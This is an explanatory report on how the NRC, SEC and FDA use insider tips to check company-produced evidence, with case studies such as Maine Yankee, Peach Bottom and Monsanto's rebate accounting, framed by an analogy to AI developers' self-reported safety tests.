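# Whistleblower programs as a source of evidence for regulators: the NRC, the SEC, the FDA and AI developers

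## What can an insider tell a regulator that a filing does not?

A whistleblower program lets a government agency receive reports of wrongdoing or error inside an organization, check them, and in some cases protect or pay the people who sent them. Three US regulators run very different programs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and other users of radioactive material. A company that wants to operate a reactor files a safety analysis containing calculations of how the plant would behave if, say, a cooling pipe burst, and the data behind those calculations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the markets in stocks and other securities, and publicly traded companies file annual and quarterly financial reports with it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, based largely on the laboratory studies, clinical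 trials and manufacturing data that the drug maker files.

In all of these fields, the company being judged produces the evidence. Artificial intelligence is similar, because much of what outsiders know about a model's safety comes from tests that its developer ran. A *filing*, or submission, is any evidence that a company produces and gives to a regulator. An *insider* is a current or former employee or contractor who knows how the company produced that evidence. A *tip* is a report of suspected wrongdoing or error that anyone, insider or outsider, sends to a regulator.

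Regulators rely on company evidence mostly for practical reasons. The company owns the reactor, keeps the ledgers and hires the people who run the trial. A late-stage drug trial can take years and enroll thousands of patients, and an agency would need a budget as large as the industry's to repeat every one. Regulators and auditors do check this evidence. The NRC stations resident inspectors at power plants, FDA statisticians rerun analyses on patient-level data, and outside auditors examine a company's annual accounts before the SEC receives them. But these checks start from records that the company hands over or keeps where an inspector would think to look.

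### Four ways a filing misleads

In an invented example, a company makes an emergency valve that must close within five seconds, and the regulator will approve it based on test results. The company runs twelve tests. The valve closes in time in ten of them and takes about nine seconds in the other two. The company renumbers the ten good tests from 1 to 10 and files only those.

A reviewer can recompute the average closing time, compare it with the raw readings and confirm that the procedure followed the accepted standard. The filing will pass all these checks because the ten tests in it really happened. It shows no failures in ten tests, while the company's own logs show two in twelve. A suspicious reviewer could ask whether the company has filed all its tests, but the people who picked the ten would be answering the question.

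The technician who ran the other two tests can tell the regulator that they took place on the second test stand on a particular Tuesday in March, that the stand's computer writes a log automatically, and that her supervisor signed the sheet. The regulator can then demand that day's log from that machine. To withhold it, the company would have to hide a record that a witness has already described.

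A company can mislead a regulator by inventing results as well as by leaving them out. If it runs ten tests, invents two more to reach a required twelve, and puts a technician's name on the sheets, she knows that she never ran those two. An insider's tip to the FDA about Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, concerned invented data of this kind.

A company could also rely on a method that its own engineers know is invalid. Suppose the test stand's timer starts four seconds late, so every valve looks faster than it is. The engineer who calibrates the stand tells her manager, who files the results anyway. The filing accurately reports what the timer recorded. An anonymous letter about the Maine Yankee nuclear plant made a roughly similar claim about a computer analysis of accidents.

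The last possibility is that the timer starts late and nobody at the company has noticed.

An insider can expose fabrication, omission and the knowing use of a bad method, because in each case somebody at the company knows something the regulator doesn't. But an insider can't report an error that nobody at the company has noticed. If the regulator had interviewed the technician about a timer she trusted, she would have vouched for the results in good faith, and the interview would have made matters slightly worse. Catching such an error takes a different check, such as a calculation by the regulator's own staff, a repeat test on someone else's equipment, or the record of how valves perform in service.

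Once the engineer spots the late timer and writes a memo about it, the flaw is known, and the company's next filing that uses the timer belongs with the knowing cases. Those cases are the hardest for an insider to establish, because engineers disagree honestly about methods and a colleague may think the delay too small to matter. She can add evidence of what people believed at the time, including the memo, the manager's reply and the meeting where someone decided to go ahead.

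### The duty to file accurately

How far the law reaches a misleading filing depends a good deal on who knew it was misleading. The strictest rule discussed here is the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9), which requires that information a license applicant or licensee gives the agency "shall be complete and accurate in all material respects". "Material" means, roughly, important enough to bear on the regulator's decision. The same standard covers records that the company must keep on its own premises, so a doctored test log can breach the rule even if the company never sends it to anyone. This requirement does not depend on knowledge or intent, so a company whose staff all believed in the late timer would still have broken it.

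The second paragraph of the rule requires a company to notify the NRC, within two working days, of information with a significant implication for public health and safety or for common defense and security. But the company breaks this duty only if it fails to report something that it has itself identified as significant, which gives it a reason to avoid recording that judgment. An insider who holds a memo in which the company's engineers reached that conclusion can help to show that the company had identified the information as significant, although the company may argue that an engineer's memo is not a finding by the company.

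The NRC has written nearly the same duty into Part 53, its newer framework for licensing reactors. There it also applies to holders of design certifications and design approvals, according to the eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*. The wording of either version could still change, because in July 2026 the agency proposed an overhaul of its licensing rules that covers both Part 50 and Part 53. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the chairman expects the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

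The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes a company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally answerable for its financial reports. Both must sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report stating that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. A companion provision attaches criminal penalties to a second written statement by the same officers. An officer who signs that statement knowing that the report does not meet the law's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so willfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

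A general offense underlies both of these and applies to filings with any federal agency, including the FDA. The U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally* section (18 U.S.C. 1001) makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, use a document one knows to be false, or conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

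Comparing the wording of these provisions with the valve example gives the following pattern. The first column applies only to nuclear filings and the second only to financial reports.

| What went wrong | NRC accuracy rule | Officers' certificates | General false-statement offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated data | Breach, if material | Offense for an officer who knew | Offense for those who knowingly and willfully made or used the data |
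| Omitted results | Breach, if material | Offense for an officer who knew | Offense if someone knowingly and willfully concealed them by a scheme |
| Method known to be invalid | Breach, if the results are materially wrong | Offense for an officer who knew | Offense if someone knowingly and willfully passed it off as sound |
| Error nobody noticed | Breach, if material | None | None |

Outside the NRC column, the cases depend on what people knew, and a filing almost never records that. So an insider's most valuable evidence may be about people more than data: who saw the two slow tests, who decided to drop them, and whether the officer who signed the filing had heard about that decision.

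### A tip is a lead

The technician's account, however exact, does not prove that the company misled anyone. The company might have had a defensible reason to exclude the two slow runs, for example if photographs show that the valve was mounted backwards in both and the company had written down before testing that it would discard such runs. Even then, it should arguably have mentioned them. The technician may know that two tests are missing without knowing why. To find out, the regulator has to obtain the logs, inspect the test stand or interview the people involved. An inspection prompted by a specific suspicion, rather than a routine one, is called a *for-cause* inspection.

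The NRC calls a tip an *allegation*, which its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 defines as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established". An allegation becomes *substantiated* when the agency's own inquiry confirms it. The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, most of them containing one to three separate concerns. Over the five years to 2024, it substantiated on average about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of concerns about materials licensees, a group that includes fuel plants and medical users. Some of the remaining 78 percent of reactor concerns were surely wrong, but a true concern also goes unconfirmed when the records are thin or the alleger gives too little to work with. In 2024, for example, the agency received an anonymous complaint of a discouraging work climate at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois,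 but the complaint lacked the detail that staff needed to evaluate it.

At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, tips from workers led to a finding by the NRC. Allegations from people on site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, and they included ten concerns about a *chilling effect*, the NRC's term for workers believing that someone is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns. Most of the concerns related to the operations department. During an inspection that ended in June 2024, NRC staff interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and judged that workers there felt free to speak up. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations and concluded that the behavior of senior managers had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The case is weak evidence about false filings, because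 it concerned a workplace and not a disputed safety analysis. But it does show how much an inspector's conclusion can depend on which departments he visits, and insiders can tell him where to look.

In one case described in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower helped staff understand complicated transactions among numerous entities, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped prepare targeted requests and the subpoenas still needed to obtain the evidence.

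Most tips do not lead to an enforcement action. The SEC received about 26,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), and filed 348 enforcement actions, or one for roughly every 75 tips. That ratio is only a rough guide, since investigations often last more than a year and many actions begin without a tip. The tip count also overstates how much useful information the SEC receives. The SEC reported that two people submitted about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025. Only 11 percent of the tips fell under corporate disclosures and financials, the category closest to a misleading filing, and the tipsters chose the categories themselves.

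### Three designs

The agencies differ most in what they offer the person who comes forward. The NRC offers protection but no money. Federal law forbids nuclear employers to punish workers (*retaliation*) for the kinds of reporting that the law shields (*protected activity*). The agency also tracks the number and type of allegations at each plant for signs that workers have become afraid to complain to their managers. This design is based on the idea that people who work beside a reactor have enough reason to report a hazard if they will not lose their jobs for doing so. Not all reports come from insiders acting on their own, though. In 2024, companies reporting in their official capacity raised 48 percent of the concerns about willful violations, a class in which the NRC includes falsified records.

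The SEC pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it can take legal action against employers who retaliate, and it pays an *award* of between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected to people whose original information leads to a *covered action*, an enforcement case with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC lists one award of $279 million, from May 2023. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, counts 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, up from 48 awards worth $60 million the year before. Despite the increase, Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the agency as increasingly stingy.

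Financial awards affect who comes forward and what they report. An award of up to 30 percent of the money collected can compensate an executive who expects never to work in the industry again, which a legal right to reinstatement may not do. Awards also attract claims that waste staff time. In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people and barred five from the program, a penalty it can impose after three or more frivolous claims. Because an award is a share of the money collected, it depends on that amount rather than on the quality of the tip. One whistleblower who helped staff draft subpoenas received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of its final order. Under such a formula, a nuclear engineer who exposed an invalid accident analysis could also receive little or nothing, since the remedy might be a corrected calculation and a small fine.

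The FDA takes tips from anyone and can inspect in response, but it has no award scheme. An insider at a drug company who wants a financial reward usually has to bring a *qui tam* suit under the False Claims Act, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of the money recovered. The suit requires a false claim on public money, such as a bill to Medicare for a drug that was approved on invented data. A drug still under review has no sales, so there are usually no such bills. An insider who warns the FDA before approval, when the warning could keep a bad drug off the market, is therefore the least likely to be paid.

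## How does the NRC investigate a worker's allegation?

NRC staff handle tips under *Management of Allegations* (2024), an internal rulebook better known as Management Directive 8.8. Any NRC employee can receive an allegation. A worker may speak to the resident inspector, call the agency's safety hotline, or send an email or letter. An NRC engineer who reads a claim about a reactor in a newspaper or on social media can also treat it as an allegation. A concern needs no minimum amount of proof or detail to enter the system.

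### From the first call to the closing letter

Suppose an electrician calls the NRC to say that her colleagues sign for equipment tests they never ran. The person who answers collects as much detail as she will give and explains that the NRC accepts nothing "off the record". He asks for her name so that the staff can ask her more questions and report back to her. If she wants to stay anonymous, he may note the number on the caller ID, but he must tell her that he has it and ask whether the agency may call it in the rare case that public safety requires more information.

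A coordinator in the regional office opens a file, logs the allegation in a tracking database and takes it to an Allegation Review Board, a panel the office convenes to decide how to respond. Staff must respond immediately only if the allegation raises an "overriding safety issue", roughly a danger too urgent for the normal process.

The board decides case by case how much effort an allegation deserves. It can ask specialists to review documents and calculations, send inspectors to the plant, or write to the company to request information. It can also rely on the findings of another body, such as the Department of Labor. If someone may have broken the rules on purpose or through careless disregard, which the NRC calls *wrongdoing*, staff must promptly inform the agency's Office of Investigations. The board can combine these methods. For the electrician's call, it might send an inspector to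 compare the signed test sheets with the plant computer's logs, while investigators interview the people who signed. The logs could show that the tests never took place, and the investigators would try to find out whether the signers knew that or had confused one test with another.

The Office of Investigations employs criminal investigators, most from other federal law enforcement agencies. According to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for fiscal 2025, the office closed 62 investigations that year, all within 12 months. It opened 11 into suspected material false statements, up from seven the year before. The yearly number has ranged from six to 13 since 2021, so the rise probably means little. One investigation concerned trainee operators accused of signing for watches they had not completed. The investigators did not substantiate deliberate falsification, but they found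 that people at the plant widely misunderstood the rules. In another case, they concluded that a senior reactor operator had deliberately submitted inaccurate documentation to his plant's system for correcting faults.

The NRC should send the electrician an acknowledgment, periodic status letters if the work takes a long time, and a closing letter with its conclusions on each concern. She can write back if she thinks the staff misunderstood her. If she insists on no contact, staff must try once more to explain why contact would help. If she still refuses, they stop contacting her, and nobody tells her the result. For tips about filed evidence, the timing matters more than the letters. The directive requires staff to evaluate an allegation before making any licensing decision it bears on, since a warning about a safety analysis is much less useful after the agency has approved the analysis.

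### How far the NRC can protect a name

The NRC generally neither confirms nor denies that a particular person made an allegation. Staff remove names where possible from documents before passing them on. Resident inspectors learn which allegations are open at their plant, but they learn who made one only if they are assigned to evaluate it. Inspectors write up a problem without mentioning that anyone complained about it, and they need approval from the head of the regional office before telling a company that an inspection relates to an allegation.

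The NRC may still disclose an alleger's name under a court order, to deal with an overriding safety issue, to inform Congress or another agency, to support an enforcement hearing, to further a wrongdoing investigation, or because the Freedom of Information Act requires it. The exception for wrongdoing investigations matters most for tips about false filings, because a claim that a company knowingly filed bad data is a claim of wrongdoing. The insider with the most serious charge against a filing may therefore also be the hardest to keep anonymous. An alleger can ask for the status of *confidential source* under a written agreement, but the commissioners can still require staff to reveal the name in some circumstances.

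A company can also work out who complained from the complaint itself. If only three people knew about a test and an inspector asks for its log, the company can narrow the possible sources to those three. The NRC withholds allegation statistics for most of its smaller licensees because an employer with a small workforce has a better chance of guessing the source.

### Maine Yankee: a tip against a safety analysis

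The clearest NRC case of a tip about evidence a company had filed began with an anonymous letter about Maine Yankee, a reactor in Wiscasset, Maine. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps and tanks have to refill the core before the metal tubes around the fuel, the *cladding*, overheat. NRC rules require operators to show by calculation that the cladding would stay within 2,200°F for a range of break sizes, because the largest break is not necessarily the worst. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, NRC staff worried that a small break might be the most dangerous kind and asked every operator for better small-break analyses.

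Maine Yankee received its license in 1972 for 2,440 megawatts of heat. The NRC let the owner raise this to 2,630 in 1978 and to 2,700 in 1989. A reactor at higher power has more heat to remove after an accident, so each increase reduced the safety margin. Both applications for an increase relied on an older computer model from Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer. The plant's consultant, Yankee Atomic Electric Company, had developed a newer program called RELAP5YA for the small-break analyses demanded after 1979. The NRC approved its use at Maine Yankee in January 1989, subject to twelve conditions.

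The NRC received the letter on December 4, 1995, from someone who claimed to be an employee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Federal Probe of Maine Nuclear Plant*. Halper (1996) reported in the *Maine Times* that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had also sent a copy to Maine's nuclear safety advisor. According to an NRC order in the Federal Register (1996), the letter alleged that managers at Yankee Atomic knew that the emergency cooling system, when analyzed with RELAP5YA, did not meet the licensing requirements at either of the higher power levels, and that someone had deliberately misrepresented the analyses to the NRC to obtain the increase to 2,700. The containment, the strong building around the reactor, was designed for a pressure of 55 pounds per square inch. The writer claimed that Yankee Atomic had left the heat stored in the steam generators out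 of its calculation to conceal that the pressure in an accident could exceed that limit.

A reviewer could hardly have raised such charges from the application alone. It contained a calculation with an accepted model, while the company allegedly had a worse result from another model that it had not disclosed.

The NRC quickly sent a team to Yankee Atomic's headquarters in Bolton, Massachusetts, where it arrived on December 11 with two observers from the State of Maine. Over four days the team read documents and interviewed employees about the small-break and containment calculations. The staff then questioned the company at a public meeting on December 18. They found that the engineers had changed how the program divided the reactor into sections and how it stepped through time, so the version in use differed from the one the NRC had reviewed. The company had not met five of the twelve conditions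 and had not shown that the program could reliably calculate the cladding temperature for every small break.

Whether an accident would push the containment past its design pressure of 55 pounds per square inch depended on the starting pressure inside the building. The plant's operating rules allowed 3 pounds during normal running, and the calculated peak from there was above 55. From 2 pounds, the peak was 54.8. The building was stronger than these figures suggest, since it had passed a test at 63 pounds and analysts at Sandia Laboratories estimated its ultimate strength at 96 or more.

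The NRC issued its order on January 3, 1996, thirty days after it received the letter. The order limited the plant to 2,440 megawatts, its original limit, and to a containment pressure of 2 pounds, until the owner submitted analyses that the staff could accept. The owner had already agreed to both limits, and the reactor had been down for repairs since the previous February, so the order did not interrupt operation. The staff considered 2,440 megawatts safe partly because an older, approved small-break calculation had given a cladding temperature of 1,348°F at a higher power of 2,630 megawatts, far below the maximum allowed.

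#### Why the agency had missed it

An allegation can also reveal failures by the regulator. The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, opened an inquiry into the agency's own handling of the plant. Thompson (1997), in *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee*, passed the results to the commissioners together with a staff review. The NRC had approved the program separately from its application to Maine Yankee, although it normally reviewed the two together, and nobody had then followed up on the twelve conditions. In May 1989 the agency's project manager for the plant closed the requirement for a plant-specific small-break analysis because a company employee had told him by telephone that the program was operational and would be used for the next load of fuel. He did not have the technical staff review the decision. The company did not use the program for that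 load, first applied it to the plant in 1993, and did not submit the result for review. None of the NRC staff on the letter's distribution list questioned it, and the agency had no formal system for tracking a company's promises. According to the Inspector General, the "theme of NRR's reliance on the licensee resounded throughout" the inquiry (NRR is the office that reviews reactors).

In the summer of 1996 the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, sent a team to assess the whole plant. The NRC announced that the team had found adequate safety margins at 2,440 megawatts but could not conclude that the plant was safe at 2,700. Jackson traced the plant's weaknesses to pressure to contain costs and to complacency about finding problems.

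This wider look found hardware faults. The NRC's *Notice of Violation* (1998) describes a cut wire that would have stopped one high-pressure emergency pump from starting automatically in an accident. The wire had apparently been cut since 1991, and the plant's tests had not detected it. There was also no assurance that thirty instruments inside the containment would work under the water that would flood the building after a pipe break. The NRC's summary of the allegations mentioned neither problem. The tip about a calculation had caused a general loss of confidence, which led to the discovery of a broken safety circuit that arguably mattered more.

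#### What the NRC decided about intent

The NRC took much longer to investigate who knew what. In December 1997 it announced that its investigators had found several apparent violations, and it required Yankee Atomic and the firm that had just bought it to show why the agency should continue to trust their work (NRC, 1997). The NRC issued its final decision on Maine Yankee in October 1998, almost three years after the letter.

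The main violation was a gap in the calculations. RELAP5YA became unstable as the modeled break grew, and stopped at an opening of 0.35 square feet. The company had run its model for large breaks only down to 0.6 square feet, and only after the operating period in question had ended, which left no reliable calculation between those sizes. The engineers reasoned that this didn't matter, because the cladding temperature peaked at a break of 0.15 square feet and fell for larger ones. But the older model, which the plant had used for about 20 years, had put the worst small break at about 0.5 square feet, inside the gap.

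The Office of Investigations considered these violations willful. The NRC's enforcement staff reviewed the same evidence and attributed them to poor judgment. They accepted that people at the company had believed in good faith that they had found the worst break. They also gave weight to a technical report in which Yankee Atomic openly described the program's limits, which a company trying to hide them would be unlikely to do. The staff still rated the violations Severity Level II, a "very significant regulatory concern", because the plant had operated without the required demonstration that its cooling system could handle the worst accident.

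Later analysis found no actual safety consequence, because large-break accidents already set tighter limits on the reactor. The NRC imposed no fine. The plant had shut down for repairs in December 1996, and its owners had retired it permanently in August 1997. Almost all the managers from the period had left, and the company ran no other reactors. The agency also concluded that the company had willfully submitted inaccurate information in 1986 about the capacity of a steam valve, but it did not pursue that violation, partly because of its age.

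The anonymous writer was right that the analysis was inadequate, but the NRC did not uphold the charge of deliberate deception. I think the difference in speed matters as much as the difference in outcome. The agency could limit the reactor's power in a month on technical grounds alone, because neither the duty to file complete and accurate information nor the rule on emergency cooling depends on intent. If it had needed proof of bad faith first, it would have waited nearly three years and not found it.

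### Millstone: practice that no longer matched the filing

At about the same time, George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, was raising concerns about a different kind of mismatch. When a reactor is refueled, operators move used fuel into a deep pool of water, and the pool's cooling system must remove the heat. The safety analysis for Millstone's oldest reactor assumed that operators would move about a third of the core in a normal refueling. For years they had routinely moved all of it, sometimes sooner after shutdown than the license allowed.

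Galatis raised the problem with his managers in 1992. In August 1995 he and an advocacy group, We the People, publicly petitioned the NRC to act against the owner, Northeast Utilities. Such petitions fall under a separate rule from the allegation program and do not protect the petitioner's name. The NRC's Inspector General later found that agency staff had known about the full-core transfers but had not recognized that they conflicted with the license. Galatis had compared the practice inspectors had seen with the license the agency had on file.

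The consequences went beyond the pool. All three Millstone reactors were out of service by the spring of 1996, and the NRC required extensive checks of whether they matched their licensing documents before any could restart. The oldest reactor never restarted. In 1997 the agency proposed a fine of $2.1 million, then the largest in its history, for many violations at the site.

### Peach Bottom: when the company examines itself

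The review board's option that takes the fewest NRC resources is to ask the company to look into the allegation. A plant's managers know the equipment and the shift rosters, and can often answer in days what would take an inspector weeks. This may be sensible for a disputed valve setting or a missing training record. But it tells the employer that somebody has complained. It also leaves the search to people who may have a stake in finding nothing, and who can change conditions at the plant before anyone from outside sees them.

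In March 2007 the NRC received a letter reporting that security guards at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping on duty. The regional office passed the concern to the plant's operator, Exelon, whose guards worked for a contractor. Exelon reported that it could not substantiate the claim, and the NRC closed the case. In September a New York television station told the agency that it had a guard's videos of colleagues asleep in the room where they were supposed to be ready to respond to an attack. The NRC then sent its own inspectors, who confirmed the problem. Exelon dropped the contractor, and the agency later fined Exelon $65,000.

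The tip was already true in the spring, but a company can easily deny a claim that guards sleep on the night shift. By September there was a video, which was harder to deny. An unannounced inspection at three in the morning might have settled the matter months earlier.

In a 2009 letter to the NRC, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) criticized the agency's directive at the time, under which staff were to refer "as many allegations as possible to the licensee for action and response". POGO wanted the NRC to refer as few as possible and considered its interim changes too small. The current directive moves partway toward POGO's position. Staff now request information from the company and evaluate the answer themselves. If an alleger has asked not to be contacted, they may call her to ask whether she objects to such a request. But staff are still supposed to request information from the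 company "whenever possible and appropriate", so a worker's employer may be the first to look into the problem she reports.

Even at Maine Yankee, the company ran its own inquiry through a Philadelphia law firm (Rooks, 1996). By then, the NRC's team had already visited Bolton and read the files.

### What a substantiation rate measures

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023, and the number of separate concerns within them fell by 12 percent. The yearly rates varied considerably around the five-year averages given earlier, which were 22 percent for reactor concerns and 47 percent for materials. The reactor rate ranged from 18 to 26 percent, and it fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in 2024. The materials rate fell from 56 to 39 percent between those two years, although the NRC had not yet closed all of the 2024 cases.

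Staff can fail to confirm a true concern, so the 22 percent confirmation rate for reactor tips does not measure what share of them are true. The same rate can also hide very different numbers of missed problems. If 40 of 100 concerns are true and staff confirm half of those, the rate is 20 percent and they miss 20 real problems. If only 25 are true and staff confirm four out of five, the rate is still 20 percent, but they miss five. The NRC counted the spring 2007 letter about Peach Bottom among the concerns it had failed to confirm.

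The substantiation rate also depends on the mix of concerns. Many materials allegations are about radioactive products sold on the internet, where the evidence may be a public web page. A claim that a manager discourages complaints is much harder to confirm. The NRC sets no threshold for accepting a concern, so it also counts vague ones that a stricter agency would have turned away, and these lower the rate without harming safety.

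The substantiation rate also does not measure how serious the confirmed concerns were. In its *Statistics on Allegations*, the NRC publishes separate tables for substantiated allegations and for those "substantiated with regulatory response", because a worker can be right about the facts even if the company has done nothing that calls for action.

In 2024, 48 percent of wrongdoing concerns came from the companies themselves. Plant managers often notify the NRC that they are investigating one of their own staff, and the agency gives the case a number. These notices are useful, but most are about a technician or an operator. Managers who had filed a misleading safety analysis would be unlikely to report themselves. The 48 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that companies can be relied on to report false filings.

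### Reading the number of allegations as a sign of climate

The NRC also looks for sites with unusually many allegations. A worker with a safety concern will usually tell a supervisor first, so a run of calls to the regulator may mean that people at the plant have tried this without success or are afraid to try. The agency therefore counts the allegations from each site's employees, contractors and anonymous sources, assuming that the anonymous sources work there, and compares the total with the median for operating reactor sites. A one-reactor site gets a closer look if its count exceeds 2.25 times the median. The threshold is three times the median for a two-reactor site and 4.5 times for a three-reactor site. The median in 2024 was three, so a two-reactor site needed at least ten allegations to get a closer look.

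Two sites exceeded the threshold, Saint Lucie with 20 and Quad Cities with 11, up from three the year before. At Saint Lucie, as described earlier, interviews confirmed that most operators would not take safety concerns up their chain of command. At Quad Cities, inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 179 people from operations, engineering, maintenance, radiation protection and security. They judged the climate adequate, though the security department had produced more concerns than the others. The count therefore works as a quick and simple screen, and interviews confirmed a problem at one of the two sites it flagged in 2024.

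Both high and low counts of allegations can mislead. Large and busy workforces produce more allegations whatever the work climate, and the staff try to allow for this. Workers at Vogtle, in Georgia, sent the NRC 24, 38 and 28 allegations in 2020, 2021 and 2022, during construction of two new reactors there. The number dropped to five and then four as the project finished. A low count is harder to interpret than a high one. The NRC received one allegation from onsite sources at Seabrook, in New Hampshire, in the five years to 2024. Workers there may settle their concerns inside the plant, or they may not raise them with anybody, and the screen does not flag a site for a low count.

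The same doubt applies to the recovery at Saint Lucie. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* counts allegations from all outside sources, and it lists 21 for the plant in 2024, three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. The drop could mean that the work climate has improved or that workers are discouraged from raising concerns. Follow-up interviews with 29 people in March 2025, most from the operations department, found no new problems, which makes an improved climate more likely.

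### The program during the NRC's reorganization

An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reorganize and to speed up licensing. There is little sign so far that the order has changed the written policy of the allegation program. *Volume 8*, the NRC's list of oversight directives, still showed the January 2024 version of Directive 8.8 as active in April 2026. The agency has told state regulators that it is reviewing the allegation process to make it more efficient.

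The NRC does not appear to have published a trends report for 2025. Its *Allegations Annual Reports* page still ended with the 2024 edition in January 2026, when a new one was probably not yet due. The NRC's monthly tables give a partial picture. The operating sites in *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* add up to 159 allegations for 2024 and 134 for 2025. Saint Lucie and Quad Cities account for the whole decline. The other sites together had 128 in each year, so workers there seem to have kept using the program at the same rate. Allegations rose most sharply at Palisades, in Michigan, from two to nine, while its owner was working to restart the retired reactor.

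The Office of Investigations opened 56 investigations in fiscal 2025, four more than the year before. It plans to prepare its investigators for allegations about new reactor types and about the use of artificial intelligence in regulated work. These numbers don't measure how thoroughly the staff look into a concern. If the agency were stretched, the first signs would more likely be a growing backlog of open allegations and staff letting companies answer allegations more often.

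## How does the SEC use tips and set awards?

The NRC decides whether a worker's concern is true and writes to tell her. The SEC does not have to tell tipsters whether their tips were true, but it may owe them money, so it has to decide how much each person's information contributed to a case. The Dodd-Frank Act outlines the program, and the SEC's rules define its terms, where the wording of one phrase can make a difference of millions of dollars to a claimant.

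### Monsanto's rebates

In 2009 Monsanto was losing customers for its weedkiller Roundup to cheaper generic versions. According to the SEC's findings, its sales staff told American retailers that they could join a new rebate program the next year if they bought heavily in the last quarter of the company's financial year. The offer helped bring in hundreds of millions of dollars of sales that quarter.

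Accounting rules require a company to record the cost of a rebate in the same period as the sale that earned it. If a company sells $100 of weedkiller in August, just before its financial year ends, and has promised to pay back $10 later, it has earned $90. Recording the $100 now and the $10 next year would make this year's profit $10 too high. The SEC found that Monsanto had recorded sales without all of the related rebate costs, and that its reported earnings were materially wrong over a three-year period.

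An auditor who matched invoices to shipments would have found them in order, because the retailers had bought the product. The misstatement came from a promise about the following year, and people in sales and accounting knew about that promise.

In February 2016 Monsanto agreed to pay an $80 million penalty, and three of its accounting and sales executives paid much smaller ones. None of them admitted or denied the findings. The SEC did not accuse the chief executive of misconduct, and he had already returned more than $3 million in bonuses to the company. The case against the company did not depend on showing that its top officers knew of the misconduct.

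That August the SEC announced an award of more than $22 million to a company insider whose detailed tip and later help had exposed a well-hidden fraud at the company. The SEC does not name the recipient or the company in such announcements, but the recipient's lawyer told reporters his client was a former financial executive at Monsanto. The award was about 28 percent of the penalties. The SEC keeps the tip secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the case the staff could have built without it.

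### From a tip to a covered action

Anyone can send the SEC a tip through its website or on a paper form. Someone who wants an award must also declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for them, but the SEC has to learn their name before it pays.

The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, nearly 19 percent more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). About half were whistleblower tips, and the rest included complaints from investors and referrals from other agencies. Staff sort this material, compare it with what the SEC already has, and pass promising reports to investigators, who may open a new case or add the information to an existing one.

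A tipster with useful information can spend years helping the SEC. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026), written by two lawyers who represent whistleblowers, found that the award orders repeatedly credited people who gave several interviews, interpreted technical documents and identified more witnesses. Most tipsters hear very little from the SEC, though, because its investigations are confidential and it sends no equivalent of the NRC's status letters and closing letter. A tipster may learn from the news that the SEC has charged her employer.

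The SEC also looks for misconduct without tips. It has set up an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI). WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) predicts that the office will spot anomalies earlier and speed up document review. Such software might have flagged the jump in Monsanto's sales at the end of the year, but it could not have found the promise to the retailers, which was not in the company's filings.

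When a case passes the $1 million threshold, the SEC posts a Notice of Covered Action on its website. Anyone who thinks their tip helped then has 90 days to apply for an award. According to the SEC's *Claim an Award* page, posting a notice does not mean that a tip led to the case or that the SEC will pay anybody. A November 2024 notice, for example, concerns Cassava Sciences, a drug developer that the SEC had accused of misleading investors about a clinical trial.

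Most covered actions appear to end without an award. The SEC's notices for fiscal 2024 are numbered up to 137, and it granted awards in 31 covered actions in fiscal 2025. The two figures cover different sets of cases because a claim can take years to decide, but the gap between them is large.

### Who qualifies

Under the law, the SEC pays people who *voluntarily* provide *original information* that *led to* a successful action, and its rules define each of these terms narrowly.

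A tip is voluntary if the person sends it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask them about the subject. The other authorities include Congress, federal agencies and the bodies that supervise brokers and auditors. An accountant who says nothing until an investigator calls normally can't get an award, even if her information is just as valuable.

Original information must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC must not already have it from someone else. Copying allegations from a newspaper or a lawsuit does not count. An outsider can qualify through analysis alone, for example by using public shipping records to show that a company cannot have sold as much as it reported, as long as the result is not generally known.

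A tip can lead to a successful action in two main ways. It may be specific, credible and timely enough to make the staff open an investigation, reopen an old one or look into new conduct, and the SEC then wins a case based at least partly on the conduct reported in the tip. Or the staff may already be investigating that conduct, and the tip contributes significantly to the success of the case.

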